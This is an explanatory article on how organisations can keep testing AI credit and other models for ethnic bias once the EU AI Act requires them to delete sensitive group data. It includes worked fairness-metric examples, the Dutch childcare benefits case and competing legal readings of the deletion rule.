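# Monitoring AI systems for bias after the protected-attribute data must be deleted

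## What the deletion rule says and why bias tests need group data

Bias monitoring means checking, for as long as an AI system is in use, whether it treats groups of people unequally. Discrimination law forbids unequal treatment based on protected attributes, which are characteristics such as ethnicity, sex, religion or disability. Comparing the groups that share these attributes usually requires knowing who belongs to each group. The European Union's 2024 AI Act lets organisations process sensitive data such as ethnicity for this comparison, provided they delete the data once they have corrected the bias.

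Suppose a bank uses a model to decide who gets a personal loan. The bank obtains the ethnicity of several thousand past applicants, compares the model's decisions by group, and finds that it rejects creditworthy applicants from one ethnic minority more often than other creditworthy applicants. Its developers trace most of the gap to postcodes, so they remove the postcode and retrain the model. They repeat the test and find that the gap has closed. The bank then deletes the ethnicity data. A year later, a supervisor asks whether the gap is still closed. By then, different people are applying and the developers have updated the model twice. Either change could have reopened the gap. The bank still has every application, decision and repayment record, but without the applicants' ethnicity it cannot repeat the test unless the law lets it collect that data again.

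### Why leaving ethnicity out does not remove the bias

A model that never receives ethnicity as an input can still discriminate by it, and so still needs testing, because other inputs can carry the same information. The legal scholar van Bekkum explains in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (2024) that a postcode can stand in for ethnicity. A bank that relies on postcodes may therefore turn down one ethnic group disproportionately without intending to.

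His longer example simplifies a real audit of the Dutch agency that pays student grants. Students who live with their parents get a smaller grant, so some register a false address, and the agency uses an algorithm to pick out likely cheats from three factors: type of education, age, and distance from the parents' house. None of these is ethnicity itself, so to check whether they disadvantage an ethnic group, the agency has to correlate each one with the students' ethnicity. It then has to try to predict ethnicity from all three together, since a combination can predict it even when no single factor does. Both steps need the ethnicity of these particular students. Public statistics on ethnicity by postcode describe the general population, and grant recipients are probably not representative of it. The auditors in the real case had no sensitive data, so they tested for bias against groups that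 the law does not specifically protect. Van Bekkum accepts that such a test can give a first impression, but it cannot show whether the algorithm is biased against a specific ethnicity.

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited 79,251 personal loans that a US online platform made in 2019 using a fully automated model without race or gender as inputs. The platform withheld its risk scores, so the researchers trained their own model on the same inputs and compared its predicted defaults with actual ones. The predictions were accurate for White, Asian and Hispanic borrowers, but too low for Black borrowers and slightly too high for women. Profits fitted this pattern, with loans to women earning 9.1% a year against 8.3% for men, and loans to Black borrowers earning 7.7% against 8.3% to 8.8% for the other groups. Relative to their actual risk, women paid too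 much and Black borrowers too little, which a list of the model's inputs would not have revealed.

One weakness of the audit is that the researchers had no recorded group data either. US law bars lenders from collecting race and gender for loans of this kind, so the platform estimated both. For race, it used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which calculates a probability for each racial group from a person's surname and place of residence. It estimated gender from first names. Coots and colleagues warn that such estimates may understate racial disparities.

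*Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) offers weaker evidence of the same leak. The researchers removed all sensitive attributes and trained a model on financial variables alone, but those variables still affected its predictions differently for women and men. This suggests that the financial data still contains information about gender. It does not show that women got worse decisions, and the models in the study passed the usual fairness tests. The researchers needed to know each person's gender to detect the difference.

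### How to measure a fairness gap

A fairness gap is the difference in a measured rate between two groups. The rate is a matter of choice, and three fairness conditions come up often.

Demographic parity holds when the model selects both groups at equal rates, regardless of later outcomes. Equalised odds holds when the groups have equal true positive rates (in lending, the share of people who would repay that the model approves) and equal false positive rates (the share of people who would default that it approves). Calibration holds when predicted risks match actual default rates in each group, so that about 10 in 100 people assigned a 10% risk of default do default.

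Here are invented decisions for two groups of 100 applicants.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 80 | 50 |
| Would repay, and approved | 72 | 40 |
| Would default | 20 | 50 |
| Would default, but approved | 4 | 10 |
| Approved in total | 76 | 50 |

The model approves 76% of group A and 50% of group B, a demographic parity gap of 26 percentage points. Its true positive rate is 72/80 (90%) in group A and 40/50 (80%) in group B, a gap of 10 points. Its false positive rate is 20% in both groups (4/20 in A and 10/50 in B). The model fails equalised odds, which requires both rates to match across groups, because its true positive rates differ.

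Now suppose that the bank corrects this and the model approves 45 of the 50 people in group B who would repay, while nothing else changes. The true positive rate is now 90% in both groups, and equalised odds holds. Demographic parity still does not: the model approves 76% of group A and 55% of group B. The reason is general. If *r* is the share of a group that would repay, then

selection rate = *r* × (true positive rate) + (1 − *r*) × (false positive rate).

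When the two groups have the same true and false positive rates, the gap between their selection rates is the difference in *r* multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates. In the example, that is 0.3 × 0.7, or 21 percentage points. The gap disappears only if both groups repay equally often, or if the model approves people who would default as often as people who would repay, which would make it useless. To reach 76 approvals in group B, the bank would have to approve 21 more people. Only five of the people it rejected would repay, so at least 16 of the new approvals would go to people who would default.

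Calibration also conflicts with the other fairness criteria in this example. After the correction, 4 of the 76 approved applicants in group A default (about 5%), compared with 10 of 55 in group B (about 18%). If the model's only outputs were "approve" and "decline", "approve" would mean a default risk more than three times as high in group B as in group A.

The conflict also occurs in real lending. When Coots and colleagues added race and gender to their model, its predictions became accurate for every group. But using it would have cut the approval rate for Black applicants by 3 percentage points and raised it for other racial groups by about 1. If Black applicants already had the lower approval rate, fixing calibration would have widened the demographic parity gap. Using the model would also have been illegal, because US fair lending law forbids lenders to base decisions on race or gender.

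The EU's Consumer Credit Directive, in the text published by the Council of the EU, similarly bars creditors from using ethnicity and other sensitive data to assess a consumer's creditworthiness. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023), it applies from 20 November 2026. A European bank may therefore have a lawful reason to hold ethnicity data for testing its model but still be unable to use them in the credit assessment.

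A bank can therefore close one gap but leave another open or create a new one. The AI Act refers to correcting "bias" but, as van Bekkum observes, does not define the word, so the law does not specify which of these gaps the bank should close.

All three measures need a group label, a record of which group each person belongs to. Without labels, the two columns of the original table merge into a single total of 126 approvals from 200 applicants, or 63%. A model that approved 63 people in each group would have the same total, so the bank could not tell it apart from the model in the table, which has a gap of 26 points. The bank may still have a record of the gap it measured last year, but that number describes last year's decisions.

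Equalised odds and calibration also need outcomes. The bank can calculate demographic parity on the day it decides, but repayment of a three-year loan takes up to three years to observe, and the group labels must still be available then. The bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. The table assumes that someone knows this, but Coots and colleagues had repayment histories only for loans that the platform had made.

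### Which attributes the deletion rule covers

The rule does not reach every protected attribute. It applies to special category data, a term from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 9 of the GDPR in principle forbids anyone to process such data. The list in the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Special Category Data* comprises:

- racial or ethnic origin
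- political opinions
- religious or philosophical beliefs
- trade union membership
- genetic data, and biometric data that serve to identify a person
- health
- sex life or sexual orientation.

Discrimination law works from a different list. The EU's non-discrimination directives cover age, disability, gender, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation. Van Bekkum compares the two and finds that disability, religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation are on both. Sex and age are not special category data. (The entry for "sex life" concerns sexual behaviour, not whether someone is a man or a woman.)

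The bank needs no special permission to test its model for bias against women or older applicants. The deletion rule does not require it to delete the sex and age data afterwards, so it could repeat the test on sex every quarter, although the GDPR's ordinary limits on personal data still apply. It cannot simply do the same with ethnicity, religion, disability or sexual orientation, which the deletion rule covers. The rule also covers tests that combine one of these attributes with sex or age, such as a test of how the model treats women from an ethnic minority, because they need the same protected data.

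Before the AI Act, a developer in Europe had few lawful ways to get ethnicity data for a bias test. The GDPR allows processing such data with a person's explicit consent, but van Bekkum argues that in many situations an organisation cannot obtain valid consent. The GDPR also allows EU or national legislators to make exceptions for reasons of substantial public interest, and the AI Act contains one such exception.

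### The six conditions and who may use the permission

That exception is now the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*. It permits the processing of special category data only exceptionally, and only as far as is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Paragraph 1 adds six conditions, all of which an organisation must meet on top of the GDPR's own requirements:

- (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
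- (b) Technical limits restrict re-use of the data, and the organisation protects them with state-of-the-art security and privacy measures. One of these is pseudonymisation, which replaces names and other direct identifiers with codes.
- (c) The organisation controls and documents access strictly, so that only authorised people, bound to confidentiality, can see the data.
- (d) No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
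- (e) The data are "deleted once the bias has been corrected", or at "the end of its retention period, whichever comes first".
- (f) The organisation's records explain why it strictly needed special category data to detect and correct the bias, and why other data would not have been enough.

Condition (e) is the deletion rule. It requires an organisation to delete the data when the bias has been corrected or when the retention period (the time for which the organisation may keep the data) ends, whichever comes first. A bank that has corrected the bias must therefore delete the data even if the retention period has years left to run.

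Whether an organization may use the permission depends on whether it is a provider or a deployer under the Act. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. A bank that builds its own credit model is both. A bank that licenses a model from a software company is normally just the deployer, but it also becomes a provider if it substantially modifies the system.

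Most of the Act's duties concern high-risk systems, which include many of those that affect people's safety or their access to work, education and services. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives credit scoring for loans as an example. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for possible biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. Article 4a(1) lets those providers use special category data for that work. Article 4a(2) lets deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models, use such data for the same purpose and under the same six conditions, but it expressly creates no duty to look for bias.

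Until 27 July 2026, the permission was in Article 10(5) and covered only providers of high-risk systems, so a bank using a credit model licensed from another company could not rely on it. On that date, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, replaced Article 10(5) with the broader Article 4a. In the recitals, the explanatory part of the regulation, the legislators reason that deployers' actions can also cause harmful bias, and that it can arise in systems outside the high-risk class, such as some tools for scoring applications for public permits. They did not change the wording of the deletion condition.

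The same regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including the duty to examine data for bias. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists their start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products under Annex I. The permission already applies, and the European Union intends providers to use the interval to prepare. A bank that tests its credit model for ethnic bias today has no duty to do so under Article 10, but it must follow the deletion rule if it relies on Article 4a. The high-risk duties will apply to a credit model already in service before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly on or after that date.

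## Three views on whether deletion and monitoring conflict

A bank that follows the deletion rule will eventually have a corrected model and no ethnicity data. Some people think the law should work this way, because the bank received exceptional permission for a particular job and has finished it. Others think the job never ends, because bias can return, and that deletion leaves the bank and its supervisor unable to detect it. A third group thinks the bank can continue to measure bias without keeping anyone's records.

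### Deletion as the end of a limited task

The case for deletion starts from the GDPR's ban on processing special category data. *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) applies this ban to bias testing. The opinion comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. Both bodies support the permission to process this data for bias testing in principle. But because it is an exception to a ban, they want legislators to define it narrowly so that organisations do not abuse it.

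The EDPB and EDPS were commenting on the European Commission's proposal for what became Article 4a. The Commission had wanted to loosen the test so that providers of high-risk systems would have to show only that the processing was "necessary", and everyone else that it was "necessary and proportionate". The EDPB and EDPS asked for strict necessity in every case. They also wanted to limit the permission for systems outside the high-risk class to biases with sufficiently serious effects. The legislators put "strictly necessary" into both paragraphs of the final article.

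The two bodies did not discuss the deletion condition in their comments on bias testing, but it follows from their reasoning. If the bank may hold ethnicity data only as far as strictly necessary to detect and correct a bias, its permission ends once the bias is corrected. IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR* attributes the safeguards, including deletion, to the European Parliament, which added them to limit the risks of using such data.

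One of those risks, theft, grows the longer the bank keeps the data. Suppose the chance of a breach is 2% in any year, whatever happened in earlier years. The chance of at least one breach in *n* years is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 10% over five years and 18% over ten. The 2% is invented, and good security would lower it, but the total would still rise each year. The damage also lasts, because a customer can't change her ethnicity the way she can change a stolen password.

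Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, describe how group data can be used to harm people. Employers, advertisers and sellers can use it to discriminate directly, which is hard to prove in an individual case. At worst, states use it to decide whom to detain or deport. Even where nobody has recorded a person's immigration status, officials can infer it from country of birth, language or contact lists. Even if nobody steals the data, a company may use it in ways that people did not expect when they provided it, and collecting data in the name of fairness can extend surveillance. Andrus and Villeneuve do not rule out collecting group data, but they want anyone who does so to deal with these risks first.

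Providers could also use bias correction as a pretext for processing sensitive data, a worry that Deman's student thesis, *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), attributes to the legal scholar Keketso Kgomosotho. A bank that could keep ethnicity data for as long as it said it was monitoring for bias would always have an excuse to keep the data.

The bank also needs the trust of the people it asks for data. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020), Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 practitioners from 26 organisations about using group data to detect bias. One worked for a social media platform that had asked its users whether they would share more demographic information. The consensus was no, because users suspected that the platform would use it to decide what to hide from them. A few practitioners were not confident that their own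 employers would refrain from using fairness data for other purposes. An outside adviser suggested that companies make enforceable public commitments to use the data only for fairness work.

A legal duty to delete is similar to such a commitment and might make people more willing to answer. The interviews cannot show whether it does, because the researchers spoke to practitioners rather than customers.

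### The Dutch childcare benefits case

The Dutch tax administration kept data on people's origins after it had stopped needing them. Until 6 January 2014, the national population register recorded any second nationality a Dutch citizen held, and the tax administration copied it into its own systems. The register that replaced it that day no longer recorded second nationalities for newly registered Dutch citizens. The administration cleared second nationalities from its central database in July 2015, but the benefits department had a copy in a separate system. According to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020), that system still listed more than 1.4 million people as dual nationals in May 2018. The department finished removing the data on 30 June 2020.

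By then the Dutch data protection authority was investigating, after a tip-off in April 2017. It published its findings in July 2020, in the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* ("The processing of the nationality of applicants for childcare benefit"). It found three violations:

- The department kept the second nationalities of Dutch applicants, which it did not need for its work.
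- It used nationality as an indicator in a model that selected risky applications for checks by staff, although a less intrusive method was possible.
- It used applicants' nationality to look for organised fraud, which was not necessary either.

The authority ruled that using nationality in the model and in the fraud searches was discriminatory as well as unlawful, because the department treated people differently by nationality without an objective justification. In *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), its decision on penalties, it fined the finance minister, who had accepted the findings, €2.75 million. In the wider scandal, as Deman recounts, officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and made them pay back large sums. Some parents fell into poverty or lost custody of their children.

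The case is good evidence that organisations reuse data they happen to hold. When the department investigated organised fraud, staff usually looked up the applicant's nationality, including any second one. The case is also evidence that outsiders have trouble finding out about such reuse. In July 2017, the tax administration told the authority that it had no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019, the department's director conceded that the first statement was wrong and the second incomplete.

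But deleting the second nationalities on time would not have prevented everything that went wrong. The risk model separated Dutch citizens, including dual nationals, from people with only foreign nationalities, so it did not use the leftover records. The department also had a reason to know foreign applicants' nationality, because their entitlement depends on lawful residence, and the grounds for residence depend partly on nationality. Nobody had collected these data for a bias test, for which Article 4a would now require technical limits on re-use. The fines were based on the GDPR's general requirements of lawfulness and fairness, not on its ban on processing special category data.

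In a separate case that bears more directly on storage, the Dutch authority fined the same tax administration €3.7 million for six violations over its blacklist of suspected fraudsters. According to the EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’*, €250,000 of the fine was for keeping the data far too long and €500,000 was for protecting them inadequately.

The best reply to the case for deletion comes from the EDPB and EDPS themselves. They accept that bias testing can create extra risks for the people whose data is used, but add that if the testing fails, a biased system may pose a wider risk to the people it later assesses, and even to society as a whole. The bank's test used the ethnicity of several thousand past applicants, but its model will decide every new application. Deleting the data protects the past applicants but leaves new ones open to harm if a gap reopens unnoticed.

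Strict necessity can therefore support either side. Article 4a permits processing to detect bias as well as to correct it, and if a gap can reopen, the bank still needs a way to detect it. But to store the old records indefinitely, the bank would have to show that it needs those particular records rather than new ones.

The Dutch authority also treats deletion as insufficient. In August 2025 it asked the tax administration for a plan to test its selection tools against the GDPR, according to the finance ministry's memo on automated selection and preventing discrimination, *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025). If the plan includes checking whether the tools select people of some origins more often than others, whoever runs that check will need data on origin.

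### Why a correction may never be final

The deletion rule takes effect when "the bias has been corrected". Katerina Yordanova, who wrote on Article 10 for a 2024 legal commentary on the AI Act, doubts that anyone can say when that is. According to Deman, she argues that looking for bias is a continuous process, so naming a precise moment of correction is difficult and probably inaccurate. Both discuss the old Article 10(5), where the rule was worded identically.

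Other parts of the Act fit this argument. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, including risks to fundamental rights, in a "continuous and iterative process" throughout the system's life. Deman points out that the same article ties risk management to post-market monitoring, the provider's duty to collect and analyse performance data after the system goes on sale. Article 15 requires providers of systems that continue to learn in use to guard against feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its future inputs. Legislators would have had little reason to write these duties if they thought providers could correct bias once, before launch. Yet by the time a provider carries them out, it may already have deleted the data that would show whether ethnic groups fare differently.

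When bias counts as corrected also depends on how it is measured, which the Act leaves open. In the invented loan example, the correction achieved equalised odds but not demographic parity. A bank using equalised odds would have to delete its data that day, while a bank using demographic parity would not have corrected the bias and could keep the data until the retention period ended. Even on a single measure, a test on a sample can show only that the gap is small, within a margin of error.

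A narrower reading of the rule offers an answer to Yordanova. Deman, who agrees with her about the deletion rule, notes that Article 10 deals with the data sets used to train, validate and test a system, and that the Act defines testing data as data used to confirm performance before the system goes on the market. On a literal reading, "the bias" is therefore the one the provider found in those data sets, and it was corrected on the day the bank repeated the test and found the gap closed. A gap that opened a year later would be a new bias. The rule makes sense as worded on this reading, but the bank still cannot detect the new gap unless it can obtain new data.

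### What companies do when they lack group data

If deletion makes it harder to monitor for bias, companies without group data should test less, and Andrus and colleagues found that they did. Almost all the practitioners in their study described access to demographic data as a significant barrier. Virtually every company that collected its own data had its users' gender and age, and companies frequently used these to look for bias. Few practitioners outside employment, healthcare and parts of finance had direct access to data on race, and most did not try to test for racial bias, although they thought race was relevant in every field. Some used estimates of race, but companies rarely put such methods into practice. One practitioner said their company prioritized gender because it was not allowed to collect other demographic data.

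Most companies with operations in Europe had data on gender, age and region, which the GDPR treats as ordinary personal data, but not on race, which it treats as special category data. The deletion rule would reproduce that pattern inside a single bank.

A healthcare model predicted worse outcomes from sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, for patients who spoke English as a second language. Staff found that part of the cause lay outside the model, because the hospital had no materials on the infection in Spanish. If the hospital had never recorded patients' language, or had deleted it as a precaution against discrimination, staff would not have known what to fix. Andrus and Villeneuve write that when nobody can run such comparisons, companies tend to deploy a system and then hastily redesign it after individuals expose egregious discrimination. Less obvious discrimination probably stays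 hidden.

The interviews are limited evidence about deletion. Most participants worked for technology companies, and 80% worked in the United States. They talked mainly about data their companies had never collected, whereas the bank has tested its model once and knows what the gap was. The 38 interviews also can't show how common each practice is.

Much of the case against blaming deletion comes from practitioners who gave Andrus and colleagues many other reasons why companies did not test for bias. Lawyers feared that a company that found discrimination and had no plan to fix it would be easier to sue. Managers worried about how it would look to ask customers for their race, or wanted to see a gain in the company's performance targets first. Practitioners were unsure what to do about a bias once they had found it. Andrus and colleagues conclude that the next step should not be simply to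 make demographic data easier to collect, since many of these obstacles would remain. A bank with the same worries could keep its ethnicity data for ten years and never use it to test for bias.

Keeping the file also solves only part of the problem. Suppose the bank had not deleted its data. When its developers update the model, they can run the new version on last year's applicants and compare the results by ethnicity to see whether the update has reopened the gap for those people. They can also test for equalised odds once they know who has repaid. But the old file doesn't include the ethnicity of this year's applicants. If the gap has reopened because different people are applying, the bank needs new group data even if it kept the old data.

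### Measuring again without keeping the records

One position tries to satisfy both sides, starting from this need for new data. A supervisor wants to know whether the approval rates of two groups differ, and by how much. The answer is a few numbers, which the bank can keep indefinitely if they reveal nothing about individuals. The bank needs ethnicity data only to measure the gap, so it could collect the data, calculate the gap, delete the data and repeat the process a year later. The supervisor would then use the series of results for oversight.

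The gain in privacy can be large. Suppose the bank tests 3,000 people. If it keeps their data for five years, it stores 180,000 person-months of ethnicity data. If instead it takes a new sample of 3,000 every year and deletes each after a month, it stores 15,000 person-months over the same period, a twelfth as much. But it has to ask 15,000 people for their ethnicity rather than 3,000.

Michael Veale and Reuben Binns, who research fairness in machine learning, go further and propose that third parties hold the group data instead of the company. As Andrus and colleagues summarise the proposal, these would be organisations that people trust more than the company, and they would collect the data and carry out secure fairness analyses. They could also help train fairer models and share what they learn. Other researchers have built on this arrangement with cryptography, or with differential privacy,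 which adds random noise so that a published result reveals very little about any one person. These techniques would protect the data from the moment it is collected.

Andrus and colleagues also met practitioners who already worked in partly similar ways. At American lenders, the teams that build credit models never see customers' race. A separate compliance team with special access tests each finished model and sends it back if it discriminates. One participant thought lenders wanted the test to be a black box partly so that nobody could design a model to get around it. This arrangement shows that a company can run bias tests while keeping group data from its developers, but the tests may not be accurate, since for most loans the lenders have to estimate race from names and addresses. Elsewhere, companies had sometimes collected racial data for user studies, with informed consent, payment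 to the participants and strict legal review. This kind of data collection is close to what the bank would need for its new sample.

Such arrangements seem unlikely to last. A company that deletes the data after every round needs new data for each test, and many of the practitioners described companies that turned down bias tests because they required new data. People may also decline to provide it. A participant from American finance said that very few customers answered optional demographic surveys, so the company used the answers only to check its estimates. If those who answer differ from those who do not, a new sample can give a wrong estimate of the gap between groups.

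If a company hands the work to a third party, someone still has to decide which groups to compare and what to do about a gap between them. Andrus and colleagues warn that if the company passes on these decisions too, nobody may end up making them. In 2022, Andrus and Villeneuve still described methods for assessing fairness under privacy constraints as very experimental and not commonly used.

The EU AI Act may also be an obstacle. Condition (d) of Article 4a prevents the bank from relying on that article to send its applicants' ethnicity to an independent auditor. The auditor could collect the data itself and give the bank only the result. But Article 4a applies to providers and deployers, and an independent auditor is normally neither, so it would need another legal ground. The article does not specify whether a contractor working on the bank's instructions counts as another party.

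### The questions that divide them

Each of these positions depends on facts or legal points that the others dispute.

**What does the law allow after a correction?** If the bank may collect ethnicity data again at regular intervals, or whenever it has reason to suspect a new bias, the only cost of deletion is another survey. If the permission ends after one correction, Yordanova's objection becomes far more serious, because the bank would have no lawful way under Article 4a to check for bias again.

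The case for deletion depends partly on how long a corrected model stays fair. If it usually stays fair for years, keeping the test file puts the people in it at risk for little benefit, and deletion is easy to defend. If gaps often reopen within months, or whenever developers update the model, a single test before launch is weak evidence of how the bank treats its customers.

**Are the substitutes accurate enough?** The bank might estimate people's ethnicity from surnames and addresses, have someone calculate the gap in approval rates on encrypted data, or ask a small new sample of people for theirs. Each method has to detect any gap large enough to matter. One that can detect a gap of 10 percentage points but not one of 3 would have caught the bank's original problem, yet might miss its gradual return.

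**Deletion may not be what prevents monitoring.** Andrus and colleagues interviewed practitioners years before the AI Act existed, and most of those practitioners were not testing for racial bias even then. If companies do not test because they fear liability, want to save money or have no duty to look for bias, removing the deletion rule would leave more ethnicity data in storage but lead to few additional tests.

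## Whether EU law lets sensitive data be collected again after a correction

Article 4a of the EU AI Act requires a bank to delete its ethnicity data once it has corrected the bias, but it does not specify whether the bank may collect such data again. The Article permits organisations to "process" special category data, such as ethnicity, and under the GDPR processing includes collecting. If this permission still applies after a correction, the bank may ask new applicants for their ethnicity. Otherwise, it needs another exception to the GDPR's ban on processing such data, such as the applicants' explicit consent.

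The EU's Court of Justice has not interpreted the deletion rule, and it has had little chance to. The old Article 10(5) was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation replaced it with Article 4a six days earlier. For now, a bank's best guide is its national data protection authority, because the EDPB and EDPS consider these authorities primarily responsible for supervising the use of personal data under Article 4a.

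### Three readings of "once the bias has been corrected"

Suppose that the bank closes the gap in June 2027 and had planned to keep the ethnicity data until June 2029. In March 2028, applicants from the same minority start to complain about rejections. What the bank may do depends on how one reads the rule:

- **Single use.** The bank deleted the data in June 2027 and used up its permission. It cannot collect ethnicity data to look into the complaints.
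- **New cycle.** The bank deleted the data in June 2027, but the complaints suggest a possible new bias. It may collect a new sample, test the model, correct it if necessary and delete the data again.
- **Never finished.** No model treats two groups exactly alike, so the bias never counts as corrected. The bank may keep the original data until June 2029.

The reading that bias correction is never finished fits the text of condition (e) badly, although it takes Yordanova's doubts about a final correction to their logical conclusion. Under this reading, the retention period would always end first, so the words "once the bias has been corrected" and "whichever comes first" would have no effect. EU courts generally avoid interpretations that make part of a provision redundant.

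The Act also does not seem to demand a perfect correction. Van Bekkum interprets "correcting" in line with Article 10(2)(g), which requires appropriate measures to "detect, prevent and mitigate" biases. Mitigating a bias means reducing it, so a bank could count as having corrected a bias once it has taken appropriate measures and checked that they worked, even if a small gap remains. The Act does not specify how small that gap must be.

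The GDPR would restrict the bank in any case, because its storage limitation principle lets an organisation keep data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose for holding them requires. Van Bekkum adds that a provider may not choose a retention period longer than strictly necessary. A bank that needs the data for two years cannot keep them for ten in case bias returns.

The retention period matters most when a test finds no bias, because the bank then has nothing to correct. During negotiations over the amending regulation, Poland proposed that organisations should also delete the data once they "are no longer necessary for the stated purpose", but the legislators did not adopt this. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a working paper with comments from 21 member states, records no other suggested change to the wording of the deletion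 condition. A bank that finds no bias probably still has to delete its data promptly, because the GDPR applies alongside Article 4a and already contains much the same rule that Poland proposed.

The single-use reading has better support. Article 4a allows processing only "exceptionally", and exceptions to the GDPR's ban are supposed to be narrow. But condition (e) puts a time limit on the data, whereas the permission is limited to processing that is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Article 10(2) and condition (f) also refer to "biases" in the plural, which suggests that an organisation can correct one and later look for another. Taken literally, the single-use reading would prevent a bank that corrected one credit model in 2027 from using ethnicity data to test its replacement in 2030, even though Article 10 will by then require the bank to examine the new model's data for bias.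 A more plausible version would allow one round of correction for each system, or for each major version of it.

The new-cycle reading fits the text best. It also suits how the Court of Justice applies strict necessity, which van Bekkum explains through two judgments. In *Schecke* (2010), the court found a measure unnecessary because a less intrusive one could still have contributed effectively to its goals. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it ruled that the EU's Data Retention Directive should have contained precise rules limiting it to what was strictly necessary. Van Bekkum infers that precise, targeted processing has the best chance of passing the necessity test, and he suggests that providers use a subsample where they can. A small new sample that the bank deletes after testing for bias meets these demands better than a large old file.

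Strict necessity also means the bank needs a reason for each new round of collection. It does not have to prove that a gap exists before looking for one, since Article 10(2)(f) requires an examination for "possible biases". But it would probably have to point to something that has changed since the last test, such as a new version of the model or a rise in complaints. An annual test with no such trigger is harder to defend because it looks like monitoring, which Article 4a does not mention.

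### Whether the legislators meant to exclude monitoring

Van Bekkum argues that the legislators deliberately left monitoring out of the permission to use sensitive data, because they wanted to stop providers from processing such data continuously throughout a system's life. He was writing before the 2026 amendment, when the permission covered only providers of high-risk systems and was tied to the data-set checks in Article 10(2)(f) and (g). A provider could therefore use sensitive data to examine those data sets, but not to look for bias in the finished model or in the way a customer used it. Van Bekkum concludes that the exception was essentially useless for monitoring bias once a system was in use.

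He cites no draft or negotiating record for this intention, but the drafting history supports him. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 would have permitted processing that was strictly necessary for "bias monitoring, detection and correction". The final Act dropped "monitoring" and added the deletion condition.

When the legislators rewrote the permission in 2026, they again left out monitoring. They also kept the limits on the new permission for deployers and for systems outside the high-risk class, although France had asked them to remove those limits. According to the Council of the EU, France argued that governments should encourage bias detection and correction as "a baseline best practice for all AI systems".

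The effect of leaving out "monitoring" is less clear. The change in wording does not show the negotiators' reasons, and some may have thought that "detection" already covered monitoring. Detection has no obvious time limit, since bias that appears in a system's third year still has to be detected. Article 10(2)(f) also singles out cases "where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". A credit model can create such a loop if its developers retrain it only on the people it approved, because rejected applicants never get a chance to show that they would have repaid. This bias can build up after release, so a check before release could miss it.

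Van Bekkum's account of the purpose suggests a distinction between continuous monitoring and separate tests. If the legislators objected to sensitive data being in continuous use, they had less reason to object to separate tests with deletion after each. A bank that records every applicant's ethnicity and tracks the gap from week to week is doing what they seem to have ruled out, whereas one that replaces its model, collects a sample and deletes it a month later is detecting bias for a second time. The status of annual tests without a trigger is unsettled because they fall between these two cases.

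### What the 2026 amendment changed

The amendment weakened van Bekkum's conclusion by giving deployers their own permission. Article 4a(1), which covers providers of high-risk systems, still refers to the data-set checks in Article 10(2). Article 4a(2), which covers deployers of high-risk systems and everyone who provides or uses other AI systems, describes the same kinds of harmful bias in almost the same words but doesn't mention Article 10 or data sets.

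On this wording, a bank that licenses a credit model may test its own live decisions for ethnic bias, while the company that built the model may examine only the data sets it uses for development. The EU's reasoning in recital 9, that deployers' actions can also cause harmful bias, supports the broader permission for deployers. For example, a bank might set a higher cut-off score than the developer expected, or use the model on customers unlike those in the training data. If deployers could examine only the developer's data sets, they could miss bias from either source, which is the kind of bias that led the legislators to extend the permission to them.

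The best argument for a narrower reading is that the same recital subjects the new permission to "the same limitations, conditions and safeguards" as Article 10(5), and one of those limitations was arguably the restriction to data sets. But a recital can only help a court interpret an article. It cannot add a restriction that the article does not contain. The EDPB and EDPS had also wanted the scope of Article 4a(2) to be "similarly limited", but they were referring to the kinds of harm a bias might cause, and the legislators wrote that limit into the article. The broader reading looks stronger, though the Court of Justice has not yet ruled on it.

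Van Bekkum gives the example of a Dutch dating app that recommended people partly based on likes from similar users. In 2023, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights concluded that the company could and must adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination. The bias may have come from the algorithm or from the mix of people using the app, so repairing a data set might not have removed it. One possible remedy was to advertise for more users from certain ethnic groups. The old permission would not have helped, because dating apps are not high-risk systems and these remedies did not involve development data. Under Article 4a(2), the company could now test its recommendations by ethnicity if it met all the conditions. On the new-cycle reading, it could test them again after changing the algorithm.

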